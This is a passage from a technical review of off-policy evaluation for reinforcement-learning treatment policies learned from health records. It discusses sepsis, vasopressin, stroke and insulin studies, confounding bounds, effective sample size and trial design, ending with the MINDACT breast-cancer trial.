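w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / μ(a_T | s_T)],

where sₜ is the patient's recorded state at step t, aₜ is what the doctors did, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new rule would have done the same. For a rule that always picks one action, a single mismatch at any step makes the weight zero.

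Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied 19,275 sepsis patients whose doctors made an average of 13 recorded decisions, one every four hours. If doctors have an independent 50% chance of matching a rule at each of 13 steps, they match it throughout in one case out of 8,192, which leaves about 2 of the 19,275 records. If the chance is 80%, about 1,060 records are left. Small errors in the estimated probabilities also multiply. Estimating the probability of a doctor's decision at 0.50 when it is really 0.56 makes little difference once, but repeating the error at all 13 steps makes the record's weight more than four times too large.

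Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by working backwards from the outcome. Researchers first train a model to predict the outcome from the last state and action. For the step before, they train it to predict what it would itself forecast for the next state if the new rule chose the next action. They continue back to the start, fitting

Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + Q̂(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁)),

where rₜ is any outcome recorded at step t. The average of Q̂(s₁, π(s₁)) over all patients is the estimated value of the rule. Every record contributes, so the variance is low. But the model often has to predict the result of an action that doctors rarely took in that state, and its errors there carry over into the predictions for earlier steps. The bias can be large, and a narrow confidence interval gives no sign of it. Doubly robust estimators for sequences add a weighted correction at each step, which brings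 the unstable weights back in.

### The sepsis demonstrations

Gottesman and colleagues used the sepsis records to show how badly such evaluations can go wrong. They derived their treatment rules using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the sequence of actions with the best long-run result. At each step, the algorithm chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

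Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned rule on 3,855 patients it had not been trained on. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly what it recommended throughout. Those 25 had an average stay of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for treatment to differ from the rule. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues called the number of patients with non-zero weights the effective sample size. The formula above gives a lower figure unless the weights are equal. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a later commentary for clinicians, summarizes the result as "only a few dozen" patients.

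With so little relevant data, the estimators gave absurd results. The scale ran from −100 for death to +100 for survival, with later outcomes counting for less. Doctors' actual practice scored about 30, and a score of about 50 would have meant that nobody died, yet a model-based estimate gave the learned rule about 70. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One weighted estimator ranked a rule of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The only patients whose care matched that rule were those who had never needed either treatment, and they were at low risk to begin with.

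The learned rules had a strange tendency to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and many had died anyway, so the records linked aggressive treatment with poor outcomes and contained almost nothing about the alternative. The algorithm therefore rated the nearly untried option above the one with known bad results. An algorithm that could decide only whether to intubate recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared once it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

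Rerunning the same algorithm on the same data also changed its advice. The researchers had sorted each patient's condition into one of 100 groups, using a method that starts from a random guess. Four further runs with different starting guesses matched the original treatment choices only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, the figure fell to 14%.

A popular informal check also failed. Researchers had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the algorithm recommended. Deaths were lowest where the gap was zero, which seemed to show that the algorithm was right. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar U-shaped curves when they replaced the algorithm's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any rule that mostly recommends small doses will pass this test.

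### Newer algorithms, same shortage of evidence

These demonstrations date from 2018, and researchers have since developed algorithms that stay closer to what doctors do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) evaluated several of them on sepsis records, repeating the analysis over 50 random splits. The values below are averages from weighted importance sampling, with survival scored as +100 and death as −100.

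| Sepsis rule | Effective sample size, out of 2,297 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual practice | 2,297 | 71.6 |
| Doctors' most common choice | 64.1 | 74.1 |
| One of their three most common choices | 628.9 | 75.1 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 19.3 | 83.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 6.5 | 67.3 |
| Deep Q-learning | 1.7 | 89.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.6 | 97.9 |

Random treatment received the highest score, but its effective sample size was only 1.6 patients, and the few patients who counted most toward the score apparently survived. Taken literally, the score means that choosing doses at random would cut mortality from about 14% to 1%. The deep Q-learning rule also has a high score, but its effective sample size is almost the same, so its score is no more reliable.

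The method worked better for rheumatoid arthritis, where doctors make fewer decisions and patients often stay on the same drug. The rule of always making the most common choice had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 779 for actual practice. Its estimated advantage over actual practice was about 1.8 points on a disease activity index. If the records include the factors that mattered, this is reasonable evidence that more uniform treatment would help. The learned rules still had effective sample sizes of only 3 to 7 for this disease.

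Language models have the same problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses. At each step it proposed eight candidate doses, with repeats allowed, and a separate model selected the one with the best predicted outcome. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, the doubly robust estimate for the system was 0.881 across 500 patients, compared with 0.667 for doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300, so the system appeared clearly better than the doctors.

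The effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The interval is narrow partly because the researchers kept the fitted models fixed when calculating it, which leaves out any error in those models. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the system, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same fitted predictions, so the two are not independent. They can still differ widely. For random dosing, fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.395, with a narrow interval of 0.379 to 0.411, while the doubly robust estimate was −1.498, which is worse than if every patient had died. Pei and colleagues report these diagnostics and say that the system would need prospective testing before any clinical use.

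*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval centred above current practice indicates safe deployment. That is reasonable only if the interval accounts for the main sources of error. Before looking at the interval, an overseer should ask for the effective sample size, preferably for the disagreement cases alone. It is often very small even in large datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), on stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients.

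### Allowing for facts nobody recorded

Collecting more records can fix a small sample but not confounding. What researchers can do is work out how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou do this by limiting how far an unrecorded fact could have shifted the odds of treatment. If e(x) is the probability of treatment given the recorded features, and e(x, u) is the probability once the unrecorded fact u is included, they assume that

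1/Γ ≤ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] × [(1 − e(x, u)) / e(x, u)] ≤ Γ.

Γ measures how much an unrecorded fact could have changed a patient's odds of treatment. A value of 1 means nothing relevant is missing from the records, and a value of 2 means the unrecorded fact could have doubled or halved those odds.

According to the records, each of the 200 patients had odds of 1 to 49 of receiving drug B. With Γ at 2, the true odds could be as low as 1 to 98 or as high as 2 to 49, so a patient's weight could range from 25.5 to 99 instead of being 50. In the worst case, the three survivors have the lowest weight and the patient who died has the highest, and estimated survival on drug B falls from 75% to 44%. In the best case, it rises to 92%.

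This range is wider than it needs to be. The weights must still average 50, because doctors gave drug B to 2% of these patients overall. Hess and colleagues consider only possibilities that fit the observed records, which gives the narrowest range the assumption allows. In the example, requiring an average weight of 50 narrows the range to 51% to 87%, ignoring chance variation. The lower end is about the same as survival on the usual drug, so a hidden influence of this strength could explain all of drug B's apparent advantage.

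Over a long sequence of decisions, a much weaker unrecorded influence is enough to mislead. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which half of the patients will survive and half will die regardless of treatment, and doctors have some unrecorded sense of who will survive. With Γ at 2, they treat future survivors 59% of the time at each step and the others 41% of the time. After 13 steps, survivors outnumber deaths by about 90 to 1 among patients who received treatment every time. An estimate from these records would put survival under constant treatment at 99%, when the true figure is 50%, and adding more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

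Useful bounds are still possible if hidden facts influenced only one decision in the sequence. In a simulation of sepsis care, Namkoong and colleagues compared giving antibiotics at the start with withholding them, and let an unrecorded factor influence only that first choice, with a Γ of 5. Their bounds correctly showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler method showed this only up to 1.75. In a second simulation, of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard estimate ranked the worse of two programmes first when Γ was 2, and the bounds showed that confounding could account for its apparent lead. The simulations were short, and poor overlap became a problem again beyond about ten steps.

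The E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses the same idea as a single number. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Survival on drug B was 1.5 times survival on the usual drug, which gives an E-value of about 2.4. To fully explain the difference, an unrecorded factor would need risk ratios of about 2.4 with both the choice of drug and survival, or a weaker link with one and a stronger link with the other. The E-value is easy to report but depends on whether the researchers count survival or deaths. Deaths were twice as common on the usual drug, which gives an E-value of 3.4 for the same patients. The E-value also doesn't account for chance unless the researchers calculate it for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With only four patients on drug B, that interval includes no effect,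 so its E-value is 1, the lowest possible.

Neither method can show how strong the hidden influence was. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice of Γ "an important yet unresolved issue". Before calculating the bounds, it makes sense to ask what doctors could see that the records lack, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a Γ that preserves the result.

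### The price of staying close to practice

Many newer algorithms reduce the problem of thin evidence by penalising or excluding actions that are rare in the records. Conservative Q-learning lowers their predicted value, and batch-constrained Q-learning restricts the choice to actions like those doctors took. These precautions make an algorithm less likely to recommend something merely because nobody has seen it fail. They don't guarantee a usable evaluation, as the effective sample sizes of 6.5 and 19.3 in the sepsis comparison show. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that these methods address gaps in the data, but confounding needs a separate correction. If a penalty stops an AI from recommending drug B, the hospital still does not know whether drug B was the better choice.

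Keeping the whole rule close to practice has a similar drawback. Suppose the hospital evaluates a milder rule that gives drug B to a random 10% of the 200 patients instead of all of them. The four who received B now have weights of 5, the other 196 have weights of about 0.92, and the effective sample size rises from 4 to 151. The estimated survival rate is 52.5%, compared with 50.5% under actual practice. Everything the hospital knows about drug B still comes from the same four people, so this apparent gain of 2 percentage points is less well supported than the effective sample size suggests. The gain and its uncertainty are both smaller than before because the milder rule differs less from practice.

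Pei and colleagues used this kind of constraint at a second hospital, where they blended each rule with the doctors' estimated behaviour until the weights were acceptable. They also made other changes, such as considering only vasopressor doses. The estimated advantage of their system fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, blended in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as the doctors. The blended rules were evidently so close to ordinary care that the evaluation no longer separated random dosing from the doctors' dosing.

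Gottesman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that past records are most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments. Records can fairly test an AI recommendation that some doctors follow and others reject, provided the records include the reasons for the doctors' choices. If almost no doctor has tried the recommended treatment in similar patients, someone will have to try it and record what happens.

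## Medical systems whose apparent gains were re-examined

Researchers have tried very few of these systems on patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies from the past decade in which an algorithm learned treatment rules from health records. Three tested their rules in a trial with patients, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on past records. When such a study reports that its system would do better than doctors, other researchers can usually check the claim only against the same kind of records, and some reported gains have disappeared when checked this way.

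### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Gottesman and colleagues used the same problem in their demonstrations.

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes how the AI Clinician worked. Komorowski's team took intensive care records from a Boston hospital, divided each stay into four-hour periods and assigned each period to one of 750 patient states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, making 25 possible actions. The team estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each action. These estimates formed a simulated intensive care unit, which an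 algorithm searched for the actions with the best long-run chance of survival.

There are 18,750 combinations of state and action. A dataset the size of the one Gottesman and colleagues used, with 19,275 patients and 13 decisions each, would supply an average of about 13 examples per combination. The model has to use those examples to estimate the chances of moving to each of 750 states. Many combinations would have far fewer examples, because doctors rarely choose those actions in those states.

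The team repeated the procedure 500 times and picked the rule with the highest estimated value, which was well above the doctors'. But in most runs, a rule of never giving either treatment also scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues took this as a sign of a flaw in the model or the evaluation, since it implied that septic patients would do better on average without either treatment.

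They offered two explanations. Nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so the no-treatment rule was close to what their doctors did. The evaluation also gave almost no weight to patients whose care differed from the rule. If a very sick patient died despite aggressive treatment, the death counted against the doctors but not against a rule that would have withheld treatment. The outcomes of similar untreated patients are supposed to correct for this, but there may have been hardly any such patients, or they may have been less sick than their records suggest.

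Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, of whom about 40% died. The best learned rule had an estimated value equivalent to about 30% mortality. They plotted its recommendations for one patient alongside the doctors' doses. Between hours 20 and 35, the rule advised no treatment even though the patient's blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum. We can't tell from one patient how often this happened, and the original system might have behaved differently because the rebuilt one used sicker patients and one-hour periods. Komorowski's team had released some of its code only four days before the critique appeared.

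The AI Clinician had also done well on a second set of records, from the company Philips. That set began with 3.3 million patients, but only 2.3% of them reached the final analysis. Patients in Boston who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the system recommended had nearly double the mortality, while in the Philips records the same shortfall made no visible difference. The second dataset therefore failed to reproduce a pattern in the first, but we can't tell from this which was closer to the truth, because Gottesman and colleagues had shown that such comparisons of dose and mortality are unreliable.

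In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) later ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records from the same Boston database. An algorithm's apparent performance depended heavily on the evaluation method and the problem setup, and random treatment sometimes beat the learned rules. When preparing the data, they removed one measurement of the patient's state because it recorded the fluid given during the same four hours. An algorithm given that measurement would have information about part of the decision it is supposed to advise on.

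### Starting vasopressin earlier

A more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), examined when to start a second drug in septic shock, a condition in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if that isn't enough, but no randomised trial has established when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to train an algorithm that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. The algorithm was trained to maximise a score combining survival, blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

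The researchers tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, while doctors gave it to 31%. For at least 5,698 patients (56%), the rule therefore recommended a drug they never received. It would also have recommended starting vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for doctors. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, the starting hour matched in only 14% of cases.

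Weighted importance sampling estimated a 31-point advantage for the rule on the study's own scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among 628 further patients from the Californian hospitals, the estimated advantage was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The main result came from a regression that compared hours when care matched the rule with hours when it did not. Matching care was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

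An hour also counts as a match if the rule did not recommend vasopressin and the doctors did not give it, so the result could have come from patients who never needed the drug. But the researchers found a similar association when they looked only at patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, and no association among patients for whom it never did.

They also examined whether confounding could explain the result. The E-value was 1.46, so an unrecorded factor would not have to be strong to do so. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for instance by draining an abscess, and these could plausibly matter that much. The published E-value matches the usual formula applied to the square root of the odds ratio, a standard approximation when the outcome is common. The same calculation for the confidence limit nearest to no effect gives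 only 1.27.

Adding hospital and intensive care unit characteristics to the analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01) for the Pittsburgh hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues consider this consistent with the main result, although the interval now just includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Two further checks tested for associations that should not exist. One replaced death as the outcome with whether a death occurred in an odd- or even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect. The odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval that included 1, so the analysis passed. But the severity of a patient's illness should not affect this outcome either, so the analysis could pass even if differences in severity had badly distorted the main result. An outcome that depends on severity but not on vasopressin would have been a stronger test.

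The other check replaced the learned rule with starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient. This had no clear association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The researchers chose this comparison expecting no effect, but it is also a simple form of early treatment. They tested three other simple rules, which all had worse results than doctors' actual decisions, but those rules started the drug late. One waited for a norepinephrine dose of 0.7, nearly twice the doctors' median. A rule that started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2 would have been a fairer comparison, because it could show whether the algorithm improved on simply starting sooner.

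The result also depended on how the researchers built the rule. When they gave slightly less weight to later outcomes, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. When they used two-hour steps, or weighted the parts of the score equally, the association with mortality was not statistically significant. These results don't prove the original rule wrong, because each change produces a somewhat different rule. But if the timing of vasopressin mattered as much as the main result suggests, similar rules would probably show a benefit too.

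*JAMA* printed a correction to the paper in May 2025. Lesnick, who lists it in a summary for clinicians, called the study interesting but not practice-changing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians, but she thought it did show that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier. The records can't establish that benefit, and the two-hour rule doesn't support it.

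A randomised trial should provide better evidence about early treatment. PRECIS-2's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a design in which 13 US hospitals switch every month between two recommended strategies. One adds vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the other waits until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* gives a completion date of 31 July 2026 and a results-reporting deadline of 31 July 2027.

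VASSPR does not test the learned rule. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support starting earlier, but hospitals will then be able to follow a one-line instruction without an algorithm. A result showing no difference would be hard to interpret. With 2,050 patients split evenly and mortality of about 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, and more if patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. An odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce overall mortality from 40% to about 35%, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss. Doctors may also depart from the assigned strategy, which would shrink the difference. PlainTrial's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* lists another trial at the Cleveland Clinic, but its target of 300 patients is too small to settle the effect on mortality.

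### A gain that came from the outcome score

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes an apparently strong result in stroke care that failed on re-examination. The study used the records of 44,894 patients treated for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain, at 20 South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. Algorithms learned to choose among six drug strategies for preventing another clot, first in hospital and again at discharge. Of the algorithms' disagreements with doctors, 57% involved whether to prescribe a statin alongside the other drugs.

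The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The study divided the Rankin score by 6 and reversed the sign so that higher scores were better, then added a penalty for death and a bonus for a near-complete recovery. Fitted Q-evaluation put the main algorithm's advantage over doctors at +0.0069 (p = 0.048). When the score also penalised deterioration during the first three days, the advantage rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the Rankin scale equals 0.167 on the study's score, so even this gain was only about 0.06 of a point per patient, while the study treats a whole point as the smallest difference that matters clinically.

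The score mostly reflected how severe the stroke had been. Suppose patients with mild strokes usually end up at 1 on the disability scale and patients with severe strokes at 4, whichever drug they take. Their scores then differ by 0.6, including the 0.1 bonus for near-complete recovery. If doctors give one drug mainly to mild cases, a model that doesn't fully separate the effects of severity and treatment will attribute some of that difference to the drug. Two percent of the difference would be 0.012, slightly more than the entire reported gain.

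To remove the effect of severity from the score, the study trained another model to forecast each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment. This forecast explained 70% of the variation between patients. The study then scored patients by how much better or worse they did than forecast, so that mild and severe cases both averaged about zero. It corrected the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. The algorithm's advantage fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

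If the models had been perfect, this correction would have changed nothing. The forecast uses only facts from before treatment, so it shifts the value of the algorithm's rule and the value of the doctors' rule by the same average amount, F:

[V(A) + F] − [V(E) + F] = V(A) − V(E).

The drop therefore suggests that the original model did not separate severity from the effect of treatment, or that the forecast used important facts missing from the algorithm's 421 features. The drop may also have occurred because the corrected score left out the extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, and so measured a slightly different outcome. A second comparison, using disability after one year in 35,744 patients, avoids this problem because neither version of the score had extra terms. The advantage fell from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) when the final score subtracted an average forecast to −0.0004 (p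 = 0.843) when it subtracted an individual one.

The E-value did not reveal this. It was 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would normally mean that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain the result. The study correctly notes that E-values concern unrecorded factors, whereas severity was recorded and entered through the outcome score. But the E-value was also far too high. The study calculated the risk ratio as the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error, and a ratio calculated this way grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the benefit stays tiny. The study calls this conversion non-standard and the result an approximate upper bound. The usual approximation for a continuous outcome divides the gain by the standard deviation between patients instead. If that standard deviation is about 0.3, the risk ratio is 1.03 and the E-value is about 1.2.

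Other analyses also found little benefit. Among 32,583 patients, no comparison between treatments showed a significant reduction in further ischaemic strokes. The study estimated that correcting for severity might also have removed up to 27% of the real benefit, but allowing for this leaves a gain of less than 0.03 points on the disability scale. There may have been little room for improvement, since more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, were already receiving anticoagulants.

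The study turns this experience into a checklist of six steps.

| Step | Check | Result for the stroke algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the algorithm's own forecast of its value with fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the forecast alone if it is at least twice as large | 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records | 0.21% |
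| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unrecorded confounding | 18.37 |
| 4 | Remove baseline severity from the outcome score | Gain no longer significant |
| 5 | Repeat the analysis with methods other than reinforcement learning | Little or no benefit |
| 6 | See whether results for subgroups hold up | Larger effects in severe strokes remained a hypothesis; a pattern across hospitals disappeared |

According to the study, three widely cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, did not report the first step or any of the last three. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has yet shown that it separates real gains from false ones elsewhere. In the second step, when the effective sample size is too small, the study uses fitted Q-evaluation instead, which is least reliable for the same rarely used treatments.

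### Records that put events in the wrong order

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the AI Clinician's averaging of data over four-hour periods. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. If the average for that period looks normal, the prepared record shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to someone with normal blood pressure, and an algorithm may learn to recommend the same.

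In the review by Frost and colleagues, 43 of the 50 studies converted irregular records into equal intervals, and four-hour intervals are standard in sepsis research. One recommended way to avoid the vasopressor problem is to pair each treatment with the average measurements from the previous interval. This keeps a treatment's effects from being mistaken for its causes, but it can also make measurements that prompted the treatment look like its effects.

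Suppose a patient's glucose is normal from 1:00 to 2:00. At 2:20 a test shows a sharp rise, and at 2:34 a nurse increases the insulin. With one-hour intervals, the prepared record pairs the insulin increase with the normal glucose from the hour before and places the 2:20 reading after the decision. The nurse then appears to have given more insulin to a patient with normal glucose, whose glucose rose afterward.

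Frost and colleagues measured how often grouping records into time intervals puts events in the wrong order, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found about 41,000 cases in which a high or low glucose reading preceded a matching change in insulin. In more than 70% of these cases, the two fell in the same interval and so ended up in the wrong order. Longer intervals made the problem worse. This is expected given how quickly staff react. The median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour interval 77% of the time and in the same four-hour interval 94%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate decisions into one.

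To see whether this affects the advice, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. They modified it so that the time between insulin decisions varied from 10 minutes to two hours. A reasonably competent program treated the virtual patients, and three algorithms then learned from its records. The two designed to improve on past treatment did better than the original program when they learned from records with the true timings. All three did worse than the original program when they learned from four-hour averages, scoring up to 60% lower than with the true timings.

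Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this. It predicted that algorithms trained on two-hour or four-hour averages would achieve results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the original program's, but in the simulator they only matched the program or did worse. The method's predictions were reasonably accurate for records with the true timings.

If researchers prepare patient records in a way that makes extra insulin appear to come before the high glucose that prompted it, an algorithm may learn to give less insulin. Testing it on patients set aside from training does not reveal the error, because researchers prepare their records in the same way. Those patients also appear to have had lower glucose after receiving less insulin. Frost and colleagues could see the error only because they could run the algorithm's rules in a simulator.

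The size of the effect in real hospitals is uncertain. The simulator tracked only a few measurements, which may have made the loss of detail more harmful. Its decision times were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Shorter time steps may help. Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* reports the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours. But in the insulin records, even one-hour steps can reverse the order of most reactions, and the vasopressin study also averaged measurements within each hour.

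Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of decisions and using methods that allow for unequal gaps between them. Such a method credits each decision with everything that happens until the next one and discounts later outcomes by the actual time elapsed. Only one of the 50 studies in their review explicitly modelled irregular timing.

### How to catch these errors sooner

In each of these cases, the evaluation relied on something that could also have misled the algorithm. The AI Clinician was trained and evaluated on data with few very sick patients who went untreated. The stroke algorithm learned from the same score that later measured its success, and that score heavily reflects severity. The glucose algorithms were tested on records with the same scrambled timing as the records they learned from. The vasopressin result held up in three outside datasets, so chance is a less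 likely explanation, but confounding could affect all of them because doctors everywhere notice things that the records leave out.

Researchers would have found some of the errors quickly if they had tested the evaluation on a case with a known answer. For example, a policy of never treating sepsis should score badly, and if it scores better than the doctors, the evaluation can't be trusted to rank other policies. Subtracting a forecast based on data from before treatment should not change the estimated gain, so researchers can check that it doesn't before they interpret the gain. To find timing errors, someone can take 50 cases where the system and the doctors disagreed and check the original time-stamped records to see whether each measurement came before or after the decision. Doctors reading the same 50 cases might also notice advice to leave a patient with very low blood pressure untreated.

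The vasopressin rule is harder to check this way. A simple early-start threshold and a better choice of unaffected outcome would have made the analysis more informative, but it would still have lacked the facts that doctors knew and did not record. Random assignment makes those facts unrelated, on average, to who receives the treatment.

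## Randomised tests aimed at the disagreements

Suppose the hospital runs an experiment instead of searching its records for evidence about drug B. Whenever the AI recommends B and the doctors would choose the usual drug, a computer picks one of the two at random, until 200 patients have taken part. Doctors may still notice that a patient looks stronger than the chart suggests, but this no longer affects who gets drug B. Stronger patients, and patients who differ in ways nobody has thought of, are equally likely to be in either group. The assignment is independent of both potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), so survival among the patients given drug B is an unbiased estimate of what survival would have been if all 200 had received it.

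Random assignment also solves the problem of poor overlap, because about 100 patients receive drug B instead of four. If 75% of them survive, the standard error is about 4 percentage points instead of 22. Chance can still put more of the stronger patients in one group, but the confidence interval accounts for that, whereas it could not account for the doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug.

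### How many patients a trial needs

For a trial that compares two death rates, *p*₁ and *p*₀, the usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two options are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. If 20% of patients in disagreement cases die under the experts' choice and 15% under the AI's, a trial of those cases alone needs about 900 patients per arm.

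Now suppose the hospital randomises all patients to follow either the AI's or the experts' recommendations. The AI and the experts disagree on 20% of patients, and mortality among the rest is also 20%. The AI's 5-point advantage where they disagree shrinks to 1 point across all patients, so the trial needs about 24,600 patients per arm.

| Who is in the trial | Deaths, experts' arm | Deaths, AI's arm | Patients per arm |
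|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement cases only | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| Everyone | 20% | 19% | 24,600 |
| Disagreement cases only, with a smaller benefit | 20% | 18% | 6,000 |
| Disagreement cases only, doctors free to ignore the AI | 20% | 18.5% | 10,800 |

The required number of patients is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a difference five times smaller requires about 25 times as many patients. Patients on whom the AI and the doctors agree add only random variation. To find 1,800 disagreements, the hospital would need recommendations from both the AI and the doctors for about 9,000 patients, but it would need to randomise and follow up only the 1,800. The doctors should commit to a choice before they see the AI's. Otherwise the AI might change their minds, and some disagreements would never be counted.

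In the last row, the hospital randomises whether doctors see the advice and lets them choose the treatment, much as the Dane County bail study did with judges. If doctors adopt the AI's choice in 30% of disagreements, and its advice is as good in those cases as in the rest, a 5-point benefit from following the advice shrinks to 1.5 points in the trial. This trial measures the effect of installing the system in a hospital. A null result could mean that the advice was poor or that doctors didn't follow it.

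### MINDACT

The MINDACT trial, which predates current AI, is the best template for a trial of this kind. After surgery for early breast cancer, many women have chemotherapy to stop the disease returning, and oncologists knew they were treating many who did not need it. They judged the risk mainly from the tumour's size and grade and from whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A newer test, sold as MammaPrint, measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumour and classifies the risk as high or low. MINDACT enrolled 6,693 women at 112 hospitals in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011, and assessed each woman's risk both ways.

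| Clinical risk | Gene test | Women | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2,634 | No chemotherapy |
| High | High | 1,872 | Chemotherapy |
| High | Low | 1,497 | Randomised |
| Low | High | 690 | Randomised |

The clinical assessment in MINDACT came from a modified version of a program called Adjuvant! Online, so the trial compared a new algorithm with a formula that stood in for expert practice, rather than with oncologists' personal judgement.

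The trial focused on the 1,497 women who would get chemotherapy under standard practice but not if the gene test were followed. Fatima Cardoso and colleagues reported the first results in 2016, in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer*. Of the women in this group who went without chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive after five years with no spread of the cancer to distant organs (95% confidence interval 92.5 to 96.2). The researchers had decided in advance that the lower end of the interval had to be above 92%, so the trial met its goal.

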